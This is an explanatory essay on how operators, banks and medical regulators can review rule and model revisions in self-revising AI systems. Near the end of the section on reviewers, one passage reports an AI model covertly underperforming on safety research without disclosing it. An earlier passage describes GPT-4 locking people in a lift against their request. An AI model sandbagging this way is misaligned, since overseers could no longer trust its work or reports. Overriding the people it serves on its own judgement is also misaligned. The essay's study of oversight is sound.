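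Kumar and colleagues also argue that people can inspect these rules. They write that a reader can understand from the sixth rule, for example, exactly when the agents will communicate. Under this rule, an agent announces its position when it stands on a square with at least two units of a needed resource. Squares with wood or stone start with three to seven units, so someone who read only this rule would expect frequent announcements.

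However, the agents are supposed to follow the highest-priority rule that applies. On such a square, the first rule makes an agent deposit if it carries a needed resource, and the third rule makes it gather if it doesn't. The sixth rule should therefore never apply, unless "needed" includes resources that only the other team needs. In the run that Kumar and colleagues describe, the agents made three announcements in 40 turns. Neither reading of the rules predicts this, and the researchers did not test how well people could predict the agents' behaviour.

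*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to enforcement, which learns rules for finding private information in court, medical and financial documents. One model applies the rules, another decides whether to add, edit or remove one, and two more write the new text. The final sets contain nine rules on average. The rest of the prompt never changes, so a reviewer needs to read only the rules that have changed. One rival method rewrote the whole prompt and produced longer prompts than MAC did, but another produced prompts less than half as long as MAC's.

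Thareja and colleagues call the rules auditable but acknowledge that longer sets are harder to audit. They say that measuring this "would require a user-study", which they did not run. So neither project provides evidence that people can predict verdicts from rules an AI system has revised.

Reading the rules may not be enough to predict their effects. One variant of MAC adds similar documents from the training data to the prompt as examples. On medical documents, with the largest model and the same rules, five examples raised F1 from 16 to 50. Thareja and colleagues argue that the rules remain auditable because the examples do not alter them. The text of the rules does remain auditable, but a reviewer who read only that text would miss the main reason for the system's performance.

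### Rules that a language model applies

A language model has to interpret a rule before applying it, and its interpretation can change with the situation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's laws that a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown when a couple asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to protect them. When the researchers kept the same laws but added that some time had passed, the model let the couple out because confinement had become the greater harm.

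How a case is presented also affects the verdict. Zha and colleagues gave five language models the same rules and the same 111 parcel disputes in two formats: the raw text of a company web page, about 6,000 characters long, and a compact record of about 810 characters. Average accuracy was 70.4% with the raw text and 78.9% with the compact record. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 65.7% to 79.6%, so the format changed its verdict on at least about one dispute in seven. The compact record also left out irrelevant material, so layout may not explain the whole difference. A reviewer comparing the rules used with each format would have found them identical.

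A model's safety training can also override the policy it is given. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that even the most advanced models tend to classify content in line with that training. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which trained a small model to follow whatever policy it receives, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. He argues that with such a model, an operator can correct mistakes by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. For example, he spent about an hour making a filter to detect requests to undress people in photographs. It did well on real requests, but he had not tried it on a second set of data.

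Rules can also make a model less accurate. When Zha and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an early, unrefined set of rules, its accuracy on 139 disputes fell from 82.7% to 74.1%. They suggest that the model deferred to the rules even where its own judgement was better. The same rules raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, from 50.4% to 73.2%. An operator that switches models should therefore treat the switch as a revision of the rules, even if their text stays the same.

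In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that a moderation policy is often only one of several layers of instructions. The model's developer can add instructions that take priority over the operator's, so a rule may have less force than its wording suggests. There may also be two versions of the policy, the published guidelines and a prompt adapted for the model. Some moderators keep the prompt secret because they fear that users would find ways around it, so users can read only the guidelines and not the prompt that the system applies.

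In a position paper without experiments, Neumann and colleagues conclude that editing a prompt cannot guarantee how a system will behave, and they call for sensitivity analyses. An operator could run one quite easily by writing five versions of a policy that its experts agree mean the same thing, then replaying the same posts with each. If two versions typically disagree on 2% of posts, and a revision changes the verdict on only 1%, the operator has little reason to think the revision's meaning caused the change.

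### Rules that run as code

Code avoids much of this variation because it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same input. When Zha and colleagues gave their refined rules to Claude Opus 4.6 as a prompt, the model decided 69.8% of the disputes in the development set correctly, fewer than if it had approved every appeal. It found 12% of the appeals that deserved rejection. The production code decided 79.6% of the disputes correctly and found 39% of the appeals that deserved rejection.

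Zha and colleagues warn that this comparison mixes the form of the rules with the engineering behind them, because the code was a separate implementation that the curator had extended during the 22-day deployment. They have not tested an exact translation of the rules into code, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the change in form alone.

The curator also never added one of the written rules to the part of the code that handles most disputes. Under that rule, an appeal should be rejected if an earlier audit has already settled the point and the customer offers no new evidence. On the 139 other disputes, the code failed to reject 23 appeals that deserved rejection, while models using the written or automatically refined rules rejected 22 of them. The explanations from the model using the written rules repeatedly cited the missing rule. A person who had read the document would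 have predicted rejections where the code approved.

An auditor of such a system therefore has to examine the code itself. Few policy experts can read 1,193 lines of Python, so a plain-language description is still useful, but someone has to test it against the code after every revision.

### Precedents instead of rules

The operator of CaseLaw, the moderation system at Xiaohongshu, changes the policy by relabelling stored cases, so there may be no new rule to read after a revision. A reviewer can explain a single decision very precisely by looking up the stored cases that voted and counting the votes. Each stored case also has a written rationale, which can help a reviewer judge whether the label makes sense. But the vote does not take the rationale into account, so the rationale does not explain what the system did. If a moderator changes a label and forgets to update the rationale, the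 system follows the label.

A whole revision is harder to review. To find the cases a policy change affects, moderators search the library by keyword and by similarity to a few examples. They then relabel the relevant ones, and the system keeps a versioned list. Any case the search misses still counts toward decisions with its label from the old policy. Lu and colleagues tested a change that introduced four exemptions, one of them for factual posts about a single person. The change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their benchmark. If the same share of a 40,000-case library changed, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 8,000 relabelled cases would need about 67 hours.

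A person can read the four exemptions in a minute, but may not be able to predict from them how a model will apply them. Lu and colleagues also gave the policy to a language model as a prompt. After the change, the model correctly identified 46% of posts on average across four levels of risk, compared with 83% for CaseLaw. They were comparing their own system with a simple alternative, but the gap is large.

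CaseLaw's verdict on a new post is hard to predict for a different reason. The system measures how similar posts are by comparing numerical representations of them, and the results may not match a person's sense of what is similar. A reviewer could better understand a revision by looking at a few relabelled cases from each group, together with recent posts whose verdicts changed because of the relabelling.

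### How rule sets decay

A clear set of rules can become hard to follow after many revisions, partly because the rules start to overlap. In a sample output from MAC, the model cited four rules as its reason for marking the same dates as private. If the operator later decided that dates could stay public, it would have to find and change all four. Thareja and colleagues also found that the smallest model tended to add rules, even when they repeated existing ones.

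Rules can also conflict. He and colleagues describe a project in which members of the public proposed principles for an AI model. One principle was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Courts have established ways to handle conflicts, such as giving federal law priority over state law. Without an equivalent, a language model has to settle the conflict itself, and it may settle it differently from case to case.

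An explicit order of priority settles conflicts between rules, but it also makes each rule's effect depend on its place in the order. The code at SF Express stops at the first rule that gives a verdict, so its default approval kept the language model from ever running. A reviewer who checked the wording of each rule separately would have found nothing wrong.

Exceptions also accumulate, because adding one is often the easiest way to fix a mistake. If each of ten exceptions can either apply or not, there are 1,024 combinations, far more than a reviewer can consider. LiSA's local rules, which describe exceptions to its broad statements, could accumulate in the same way.

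A library of precedents can come to perform worse even when every label is correct, because the cases that appear most often get too many votes. In tests of CaseLaw, F1 fell from 84 to 70 when three quarters of the stored cases had near-duplicates. The lowest recall for any label fell from 77% to 51% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest.

### Listing every verdict that changes

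For some rule sets, software can work out the exact effect of a revision. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler et al., 2005) describes software that compares two versions of the rules for who may open which files or records, and finds every kind of request that would get a different answer. Reviewers can then check the changed answers without working out how all the rules interact.

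The same idea works for a simple filter. Suppose it applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. Remove posts with links from new accounts.
2. Remove gambling advertisements.
3. Allow everything else.

Registered charities complain that when they first join, the filter removes links to their appeals. The system proposes putting a new rule, "Allow posts from registered charities," at the top of the list. Posts have four yes-or-no features, so there are 16 kinds of post. The revision changes the verdict on five of them, all from charities.

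| New account | Link | Gambling advertisement | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Remove | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove | Allow |
| Yes | No | Yes | Remove | Allow |
| No | Yes | Yes | Remove | Allow |
| No | No | Yes | Remove | Allow |

The charities asked for only the change in the first row. The other four changes would let charities advertise gambling, such as a fundraising casino night. If the operator puts the gambling rule first and the charity rule second, only the first row changes. The new rule's wording is the same in either order, so a reviewer who read only that rule could not tell which effect it would have.

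This analysis is complete because the rules use a fixed list of features with known values. Real posts have no reliable label for "gambling advertisement", so a classifier or language model has to decide whether the term applies. There is also no complete list of possible posts to check, so the operator can only replay a sample. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen posts changes verdict, the operator can be 95% confident that the revision affects fewer than about 0.03% of posts. On a network with a million posts a day, it could still affect about 300 of them.

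A language model may also give different verdicts on the same post when the same version runs twice. The operator should therefore replay the posts through the old version twice and count how often the verdicts differ. If the two runs differ on 100 of 10,000 posts, and the old and new versions differ on 150, the revision probably accounts for only about a third of the changed verdicts.

Random samples also contain few unusual combinations, such as a gambling advertisement from a new charity. Reviewers can write such examples themselves, changing one feature at a time. This gives the operator some of the benefit of a complete list, if reviewers think of the right features.

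### Testing whether people can predict the verdicts

The operator can test a revised text by having reviewers read it, predict the verdicts on stored cases, and compare their predictions with the system's verdicts. Most filters allow nearly all posts, so a reviewer could score well by always predicting "allow". At least half the cases should therefore be ones where the old and new versions give different verdicts.

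A second group should read the old text and predict the new version's verdicts on the same cases. If readers of the new text are right 80% of the time on the cases whose verdicts changed, and readers of the old text only 30%, then people can learn a good deal about the change from the new wording. If both groups are right about half the time, people can't learn about the change by reading the rules.

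When reviewers mispredict the system's decisions and disagree with one another, the text is probably ambiguous. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the system is probably not applying the text as people understand it.

He and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of a panel thinks that a case breaks a rule, the entropy is

−*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*).

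Disagreement, measured as entropy, is 1 when the panel splits evenly, 0.47 when nine out of ten agree, and 0 when everyone does. Using 5,000 scenarios from a collection of chatbot conversations, He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of interpreters more consistent, as did adding instructions on how to interpret the rules.

Agreement does not make a rule correct. An operator could clarify "minimise harm" by limiting it to physical injury or by including damage to reputation. Both versions might produce consistent verdicts, but they are different policies, and someone with authority has to choose between them. He et al. also point out that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose to cover situations they did not foresee. Courts can correct bad interpretations of law, but AI systems usually have no comparable check.

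### Testing whether the text causes the verdicts

Reviewers may predict verdicts correctly just because they and the model share common sense. To test whether a rule has any effect, the operator can delete it and replay the cases. If the filter still removes 95% of gambling advertisements without the gambling rule, something else causes most of those removals.

If deleting a rule changes nothing, another rule may be producing the same behaviour. In the MAC example, deleting one of the four rules about dates might change nothing, while deleting all four might change a lot. Even then, the model might continue to mark dates, because it is instructed to mark anything doubtful and to use its own judgement if it has no rules. A stronger test is to replace a rule with its opposite. If the model removes gambling advertisements even when the policy expressly permits them, the operator cannot change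 that behaviour by editing the text.

### Checking the stated reason for a revision

Self-revising systems often produce a reason for each change, and a plausible reason may reassure reviewers. Some of MAC's sample reasons are weak. The reason for one new rule was that the system was missing private terms and new rules would cover them, which would fit almost any addition. The reason for one edit described "1 May 1993" as a general reference to time and "26 April 1993" as a reference to a specific legal event. These are the same kind of date, so a reader cannot use the distinction to tell which dates the edited rule should cover.

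The operator can compare the stated reason for a revision with the decisions that the revision changed. Suppose the reason is to allow news reports about gambling laws. Reviewers read a mixture of posts, without knowing which ones the filter now treats differently, and mark those that are such reports. If only 50 of the 200 posts with changed decisions qualify, the reason explains a quarter of the changes. If the filter still removes many qualifying posts, the revision has also failed to achieve its purpose.

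Zha and colleagues describe a rule revision that was made for a sensible reason but had a harmful side effect. They wrote rules to help three language models recognise hearsay, which in US law is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The models were missing some hearsay about a speaker's state of mind, so the researchers clarified in the rules that such statements count. The table shows how many test cases each model got right.

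| Model | Ordinary hearsay, before | After | Statements not offered as proof of their truth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The revision fixed the intended problem but made the models find hearsay where there was none. Overall accuracy still rose for Haiku and Kimi, so a gate that checked only overall accuracy would have approved the change for both. A second revision repaired most of the damage. The final scores are probably too high because the researchers used some mistakes from the test cases when writing the first revision, but that does not explain the side effect.

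### Reviewers whose standards shift

All of these tests rely on people whose own standards may change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine people with experience building AI products to grade a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, organisations and other names from tweets and describe them. A tool used the participants' grades to help choose automatic checks for the rest of the output.

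As participants graded more examples, they changed their definitions of a good answer and added new criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One of the two who graded before choosing any criteria said grading had revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting. The study was small and the task had low stakes, but people who judge borderline posts could easily change their criteria in the same way.

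This kind of drift can be useful, because people often discover what they want from a policy only when they see difficult cases. But it can bias comparisons between two versions of a rule set. If reviewers grade the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, and become stricter in between, the new version will look worse than it is. To avoid this, the operator can hold a practice round, have the reviewers write down the criteria they arrive at, and then mix cases from both versions in random order. The operator can also repeat a few early cases near the end to measure how far the reviewers' standards have moved.

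Reviewers may also miss errors because of which cases they choose to read. Eight of the nine participants judged the automatic checks mainly by reading the answers that the checks had rejected. Only one went through the results row by row to see whether the checks had missed any bad answers. Moderators who review a revision this way would notice permitted posts that it removes, but not violations that it lets through. The operator should therefore choose the cases that moderators review.

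AI models could review far more cases than people can. But the operator should mix in cases with known answers to check the models' work, because OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

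## What credit scoring requires when a model changes

Banks were revising credit scoring models long before social networks had filters. A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income and past repayments, and the bank normally lends if the total reaches a cutoff. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), published by the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, explained how to monitor a scorecard and when to replace it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, extended similar practices to almost every quantitative model a bank uses. US regulators withdrew both documents in April 2026, but they describe the practices in far more detail than the guidance that replaced them.

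### One scorecard revision, from proposal to release

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 personal loan applications a month, and 6,000 of the applicants reach its cutoff score of 200. The bank monitors its scorecard with two kinds of report. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the people whose records the bank used to build the scorecard, for example by using the population stability index. These reports are available almost immediately. Back-end reports show whether borrowers repaid, but the bank may have to wait 18 to 24 months to learn which new borrowers were good risks.

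A bank doesn't always need a new scorecard when repayment worsens. In an example from the OCC, a score of 200 used to mean 60 good borrowers for every bad one, and now means 30. If the odds have halved at every score, the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly and the bank can raise its cutoff. On a scale where the odds double every 20 points, a cutoff of 220 would restore odds of 60 to 1. But if the odds now rise more slowly with the score, the scorecard has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones, and changing the cutoff can't fix that. A replacement may take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

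The bank also learns from overrides, when a loan officer goes against the scorecard. Suppose officers decline 300 of the 6,000 applicants who reached the cutoff, a high-side override rate of 5%, and approve 200 of the 4,000 who did not, a low-side rate of 5%. Officers record a reason each time, which may be a bank policy, information the scorecard lacks, or intuition. Most of the 200 low-side approvals went to people with large savings at the bank, which the scorecard ignores. Two years later, these borrowers have repaid better than people who scored just above 200. Under the 2011 guidance, overrides that consistently improve on a model are often a sign that it needs revision, so the bank's analysts propose giving points for savings.

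Some banks understate their override rate by sending applicants with scores from 190 to 210 to an analyst and leaving them out of the calculation. The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cutoff when counting overrides. A social network that sends borderline posts to reviewers could make the same omission, and would lose the cases that best show where its filter is weak.

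The proposal then goes to validators. The 2011 guidance called for validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. They also needed the expertise to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Validators check whether the development data resemble the bank's applicants, and change the inputs slightly to see how the score responds. If an applicant with $10,000 in savings gets 25 points more than one with $9,900, the validators would probably send the revision back, since applicants could raise their scores by borrowing $100 for a day.

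Next, the bank runs the old and new scorecards on the same past applicants, which the 2011 guidance calls parallel outcomes analysis. Suppose the new scorecard also approves 6,000 people a month, but not exactly the same people.

| Verdict of the scorecards | Applicants a month | Does the bank know whether they repaid? |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 5,600 | Yes, unless an officer declined them |
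| Only the old one approves | 400 | Yes, unless an officer declined them |
| Only the new one approves | 400 | Only if an officer approved them anyway |
| Neither approves | 3,600 | Only if an officer approved them anyway |

The guidance called for the adjusted model to outperform the original before replacing it. That is stricter than the release gates described earlier, which allow a small loss each time. But the bank can't tell from its records whether the new scorecard is better. It knows how the 400 people it would now decline have repaid, but of the 400 it would now approve, it knows this only for those whom officers approved despite the old scorecard. Reject inference can estimate how the others would have repaid, but only by making assumptions.

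A staged release can provide evidence about a changed model. Lenders call this champion-challenger testing, where the champion is the current method and the challenger is the new one. According to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, the company's credit management system TRIAD, launched in the mid-1980s, uses this approach. *How champion challenger testing prevents portfolio spikes*, from GDS Link, another software vendor, recommends replaying past applications first and then splitting live ones 90 to 10.

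With that split, the challenger decides 1,000 of the bank's applications a month, including 40 from people whom only the new scorecard would approve. The champion decides the other 9,000, including 360 from people whom only the old scorecard would approve. After three months, the bank has lent to 120 people in the first group and 1,080 in the second. If 3% of the first group and 7% of the second eventually default, the difference will be about 2.3 times its standard error. That is reasonable evidence for the new scorecard, but the bank still has to wait 18 to 24 months to learn how the last of these loans perform. Missed first payments can give an early warning. The 2011 guidance recommends such measures, but not as a substitute for the full test.

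If the challenger wins, it becomes the champion. The bank then updates its model inventory, which lists each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, last update, the people responsible for it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. Only approved staff can change the code, and the bank logs every change. The OCC also recommended a log of other events that might affect lending results, because the effects of a new marketing campaign, for example, can look like a failing scorecard, but many banks did not keep one.

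### The US rules since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the 1997 guidance on scorecards.

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

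| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Validate material changes before they take effect | The timing of validation may depend on how often and how much a model changes |
| Old and revised models | Test both against the same outcomes | No specific test |
| Overrides | Track them and analyse the reasons | Not discussed |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
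| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective, but rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Vendors' models | Obtain evidence and test results from the vendor, and plan for losing the product | Understand the model and monitor its results, even without access to the code |

SR 26-2 keeps the main elements of the older practice, including an inventory, ongoing monitoring and comparison with real outcomes. Monitoring should show whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and poor results may call for adjusting or redeveloping it. But the guidance drops the parts that dealt most directly with revisions. It also doesn't cover how a vendor should tell a bank about changes, so if a vendor's fraud model revises itself overnight, the bank may first notice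 the change in its own results.

The definition of a model is also narrower. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition also excludes deterministic rule-based processes if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use.

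These exclusions matter when a language model writes fixed rules. Suppose it reads a bank's fraud cases and writes, "Hold any payment over $2,000 from a new phone to a new payee." Ordinary software then applies the rule. The language model is outside the guidance because it is generative AI. The rule is probably outside too, because it is deterministic and gives a yes or no instead of an estimate. If someone chose the $2,000 limit by minimising expected losses on past payments, the exclusion for rules might not apply, because the design used statistics. Even then, the rule would probably be outside the guidance, because it is too simple to count as a complex method for producing estimates.

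A bank could therefore replace a fraud classifier with 200 rules written by a language model, hold much the same payments, and no longer have anything that clearly falls under SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that banks may be able to remove simple rule-based systems from their model inventories. The regulators still expect banks to use their own governance to set suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

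The OCC has since addressed part of this gap in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on November 4. The title is the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, their power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. On that view, the 200 fraud rules would deserve about as much attention as the classifier they replaced.

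The OCC's framework is not binding either. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that a bank may reassess each use of AI after a material change, and may adjust how frequent and independent its checks are based on how fast the system changes. A bank could therefore apply either stricter or looser checks to a system that revises itself daily.

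Bank examiners are asking about AI even without binding rules. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that these questions had become part of routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have received a list of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

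### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union has gone further in defining a material change, at least for the internal rating models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Under Delegated Regulation 529/2014, a bank needed its supervisor's approval for the largest changes, had to give notice before making medium-sized ones, and could report the rest afterwards. The regulation classified some changes by type and others by their effect on risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other assets adjusted for risk.

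A change needed approval if it reduced the bank's total risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5%, or the part covered by the model by at least 15%. A reduction of at least 5% in that part required advance notice. Suppose a bank had €100 billion in risk-weighted assets and one model covered €4 billion of them. A revision that cut the €4 billion by €600 million (15%) would need approval. A cut of €200 million (5%) would need advance notice, and a cut of €50 million (1.25%) could usually wait for the later report.

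A moderation operator could set similar tiers but would need a different measure. The European figures are net totals, so increases for some borrowers can cancel decreases for others. Likewise, a filter that starts removing 2,000 permitted posts and stops removing 2,000 violations removes the same number of posts as before. The share of verdicts that change would measure materiality better, with separate limits for groups that a revision might affect heavily.

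The European regulation also barred banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. This rule stops deliberate evasion, but not the bio-creep that can result from genuinely separate revisions.

In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. It covers models that recalibrate dynamically, so banks must include automatic updates in their model risk management. It is hard to decide when many small recalibrations amount to a new model. An annual validation could come months after that point, but validating after every recalibration would defeat the purpose of automating recalibration.

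Canada's banking regulator has taken a broader approach than its US counterparts. Its guideline E-23, published in September 2025, explicitly covers AI and machine learning and applies to insurers as well as banks. It takes effect on May 1, 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender must also explain why it turned down an application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must either give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty comes from a statute, so the withdrawal of SR 11-7 did not affect it, and the rule contains no exception for complex models.

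The reasons in the letter have to be the ones that led to the decision. This becomes difficult if the scorecard changes before the letter goes out, for example if the bank declines someone on March 1, releases its revised scorecard on March 10 and writes the letter on March 15. One common way to find the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and list the largest shortfalls.

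| Factor | Points compared with the average, March 1 version | Points compared with the average, March 10 version |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card balances | −25 | −15 |
| Time in current job | −15 | −5 |
| Payment history | −10 | −10 |
| Income | +8 | +5 |
| Savings | Not scored | −30 |

The two main reasons for the refusal were card balances and time in the job. If the letter-writing software uses the version in force on March 15, it will list savings first, although the bank never considered savings. The applicant might then put money aside, even though paying off a credit card would have helped more.

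The bank can prevent this by storing the reasons when it makes the decision, together with the scorecard's version number and the applicant's data. Keeping only the old scorecard is not enough, because the applicant's card balances may have changed before anyone reruns it. If the revised scorecard would have approved the applicant, the letter must still explain the original refusal, but the bank could reasonably invite the person to apply again.

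A bank can explain a refusal more easily with fixed rules than with a classifier, because it can record which rule led to the refusal. If a language model makes the decision directly, the bank would have to check the model's stated reasons with tests like those in the previous section.

### The complaint about paperwork

Banks complained that the 2011 guidance had turned into a compliance exercise. Orrick, a law firm, describes substantial spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and examiners treated it as if it were law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, added to the confusion in 2019 when it concluded that the guidance was legally a rule that the agencies should have submitted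 to Congress.

The complaint is believable. When nobody has changed a scorecard and the lender's customers are much the same, a yearly review may produce a long report from which the lender learns little. US Bank's validation of its alert software, described earlier, was no more useful.

But US Bank failed on independence, which the 2011 guidance had asked for and its successor plays down. The 2011 guidance also contained a good test for empty procedure. It suggested judging validators' influence by actual cases in which their work had led the bank to change a model or its use. An operator of a self-revising system could apply the same test to its human reviewers. If they have approved all of the last 300 revisions, the revisions may have been good, or the reviewers may not have been reading them. The operator could find out by occasionally submitting a revision it knows is bad.

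Critics of the new approach also say it does not fully replace the old one. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks must now resolve many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, on their own. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The case for flexible guidance is strongest for small banks with simple models and weaker for systems that change every week, because their operators have the least time to work out good practice after something goes wrong.

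### How far the precedent reaches

Banks can check credit scores against whether borrowers repay, which depends little on the bank's opinion of them. Most enforcement systems lack such a check. A moderation operator can have people label a post within a day, much sooner than a bank can learn whether a loan will be repaid, but the label is still a judgement about what the policy means. If the reviewers misunderstand the policy, no later event will reveal their mistake. Fraud control is somewhere in between, because cardholders dispute many of the payments that the bank wrongly allowed.

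Credit scoring's methods are also practical because its models change slowly. A bank that takes a year or more to build a scorecard can wait two years for test results. A system that releases a version every week would go through 78 to 104 versions in the 18 to 24 months before the quality of the first version's loans was known. The test would then have compared the challenger with a champion that nobody used anymore. Such a system has to rely on replay and blind audit samples for most decisions, with an occasional long test against a frozen reference.

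The ownership requirement is easier to copy. Under the 2011 guidance, every model had an owner accountable for its use and performance, and the inventory listed who had developed and validated it. When a language model writes a rule overnight, the rule may have no human author, but the operator can still make one person accountable for the process that produces the rules, including the feedback it accepts and the gate it uses. Overrides are also easy to log, since reviewers and appeal staff already reverse the system's verdicts every day.

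Banking's definition of risk would suit enforcement systems poorly. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank loses money when it lends to someone who defaults, so it has a strong reason to find these mistakes. When it turns away someone who would have repaid, it loses only the profit it would have made, and the applicant bears most of the harm. A social network may lose nothing when it wrongly removes a post. If it measured risk only by its own losses, even a well-run inventory and validation team could overlook most of its false positives.

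## Which changes a system may make alone, and what records it must keep

The operator of a filter that must handle new scams every week can either lock the system, so that nothing changes until someone approves a new version, or let it adapt on its own. Medical regulators faced the same choice when manufacturers began to sell software that learns. The US regulator chose a middle course, approving the limits and method of change in advance.

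### Locked and adaptive systems

The main argument for locking a system is that approval then applies to the version people use. Test results stay relevant for longer, and staff can learn where the system tends to go wrong. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, add a security argument. An attacker who fools a locked medical system affects individual results, but one who feeds false data to an adaptive system can affect every later result. An adaptive system can also suddenly lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Either problem can arise long after approval.

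The argument for letting a system adapt is that new threats can appear while changes await approval. Sangfor can retrain its guardrail in about a day. If it could release new versions only once a year, a threat that appeared at a random time would go unaddressed for six months on average. Error rates can also change when a model is locked, as they did for Feng's frozen model of Yelp reviews.

### Different verdicts at different times and places

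A system that adapts may treat the same case differently depending on the date and, if each site has its own copy, on the site. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that in medicine, change over time should not by itself raise equity issues, because with proper regulation, later patients should get better care. They worry more about differences between sites, since one hospital's copy might stop improving or develop a bias while the others get better.

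The argument about time is less convincing for enforcement, because a stricter filter is no improvement for the person whose post it removes. Suppose a filter allows a joke in March but removes the same joke when another user posts it in September. The operator can justify this if the policy has changed, the joke has acquired a new meaning, or the March decision was a mistake. Otherwise, the second user has lost a post only because they posted it later.

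If a revision makes the rules more lenient, an operator could run the new version on recently removed posts and restore those it allows. Similarly, in EU criminal law, an offender benefits if the legislature reduces the penalty after the offence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance on changes to medical devices, likewise asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and whether they plan to tell people about clinically important differences.

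A manufacturer can keep its model the same everywhere by using federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the results. But Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a single model may work poorly at many sites, or well only for the largest group. A word may be a slur in one country and a harmless nickname in another, so a filter with one rule for both will be wrong in one of them. Local differences are therefore sometimes fairer than uniform rules, but the operator needs a reason for each difference and separate error rates for each place.

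### Approving a plan for change

Under US law, a manufacturer generally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets it avoid a new application for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, if FDA has authorised the plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

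- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same change.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

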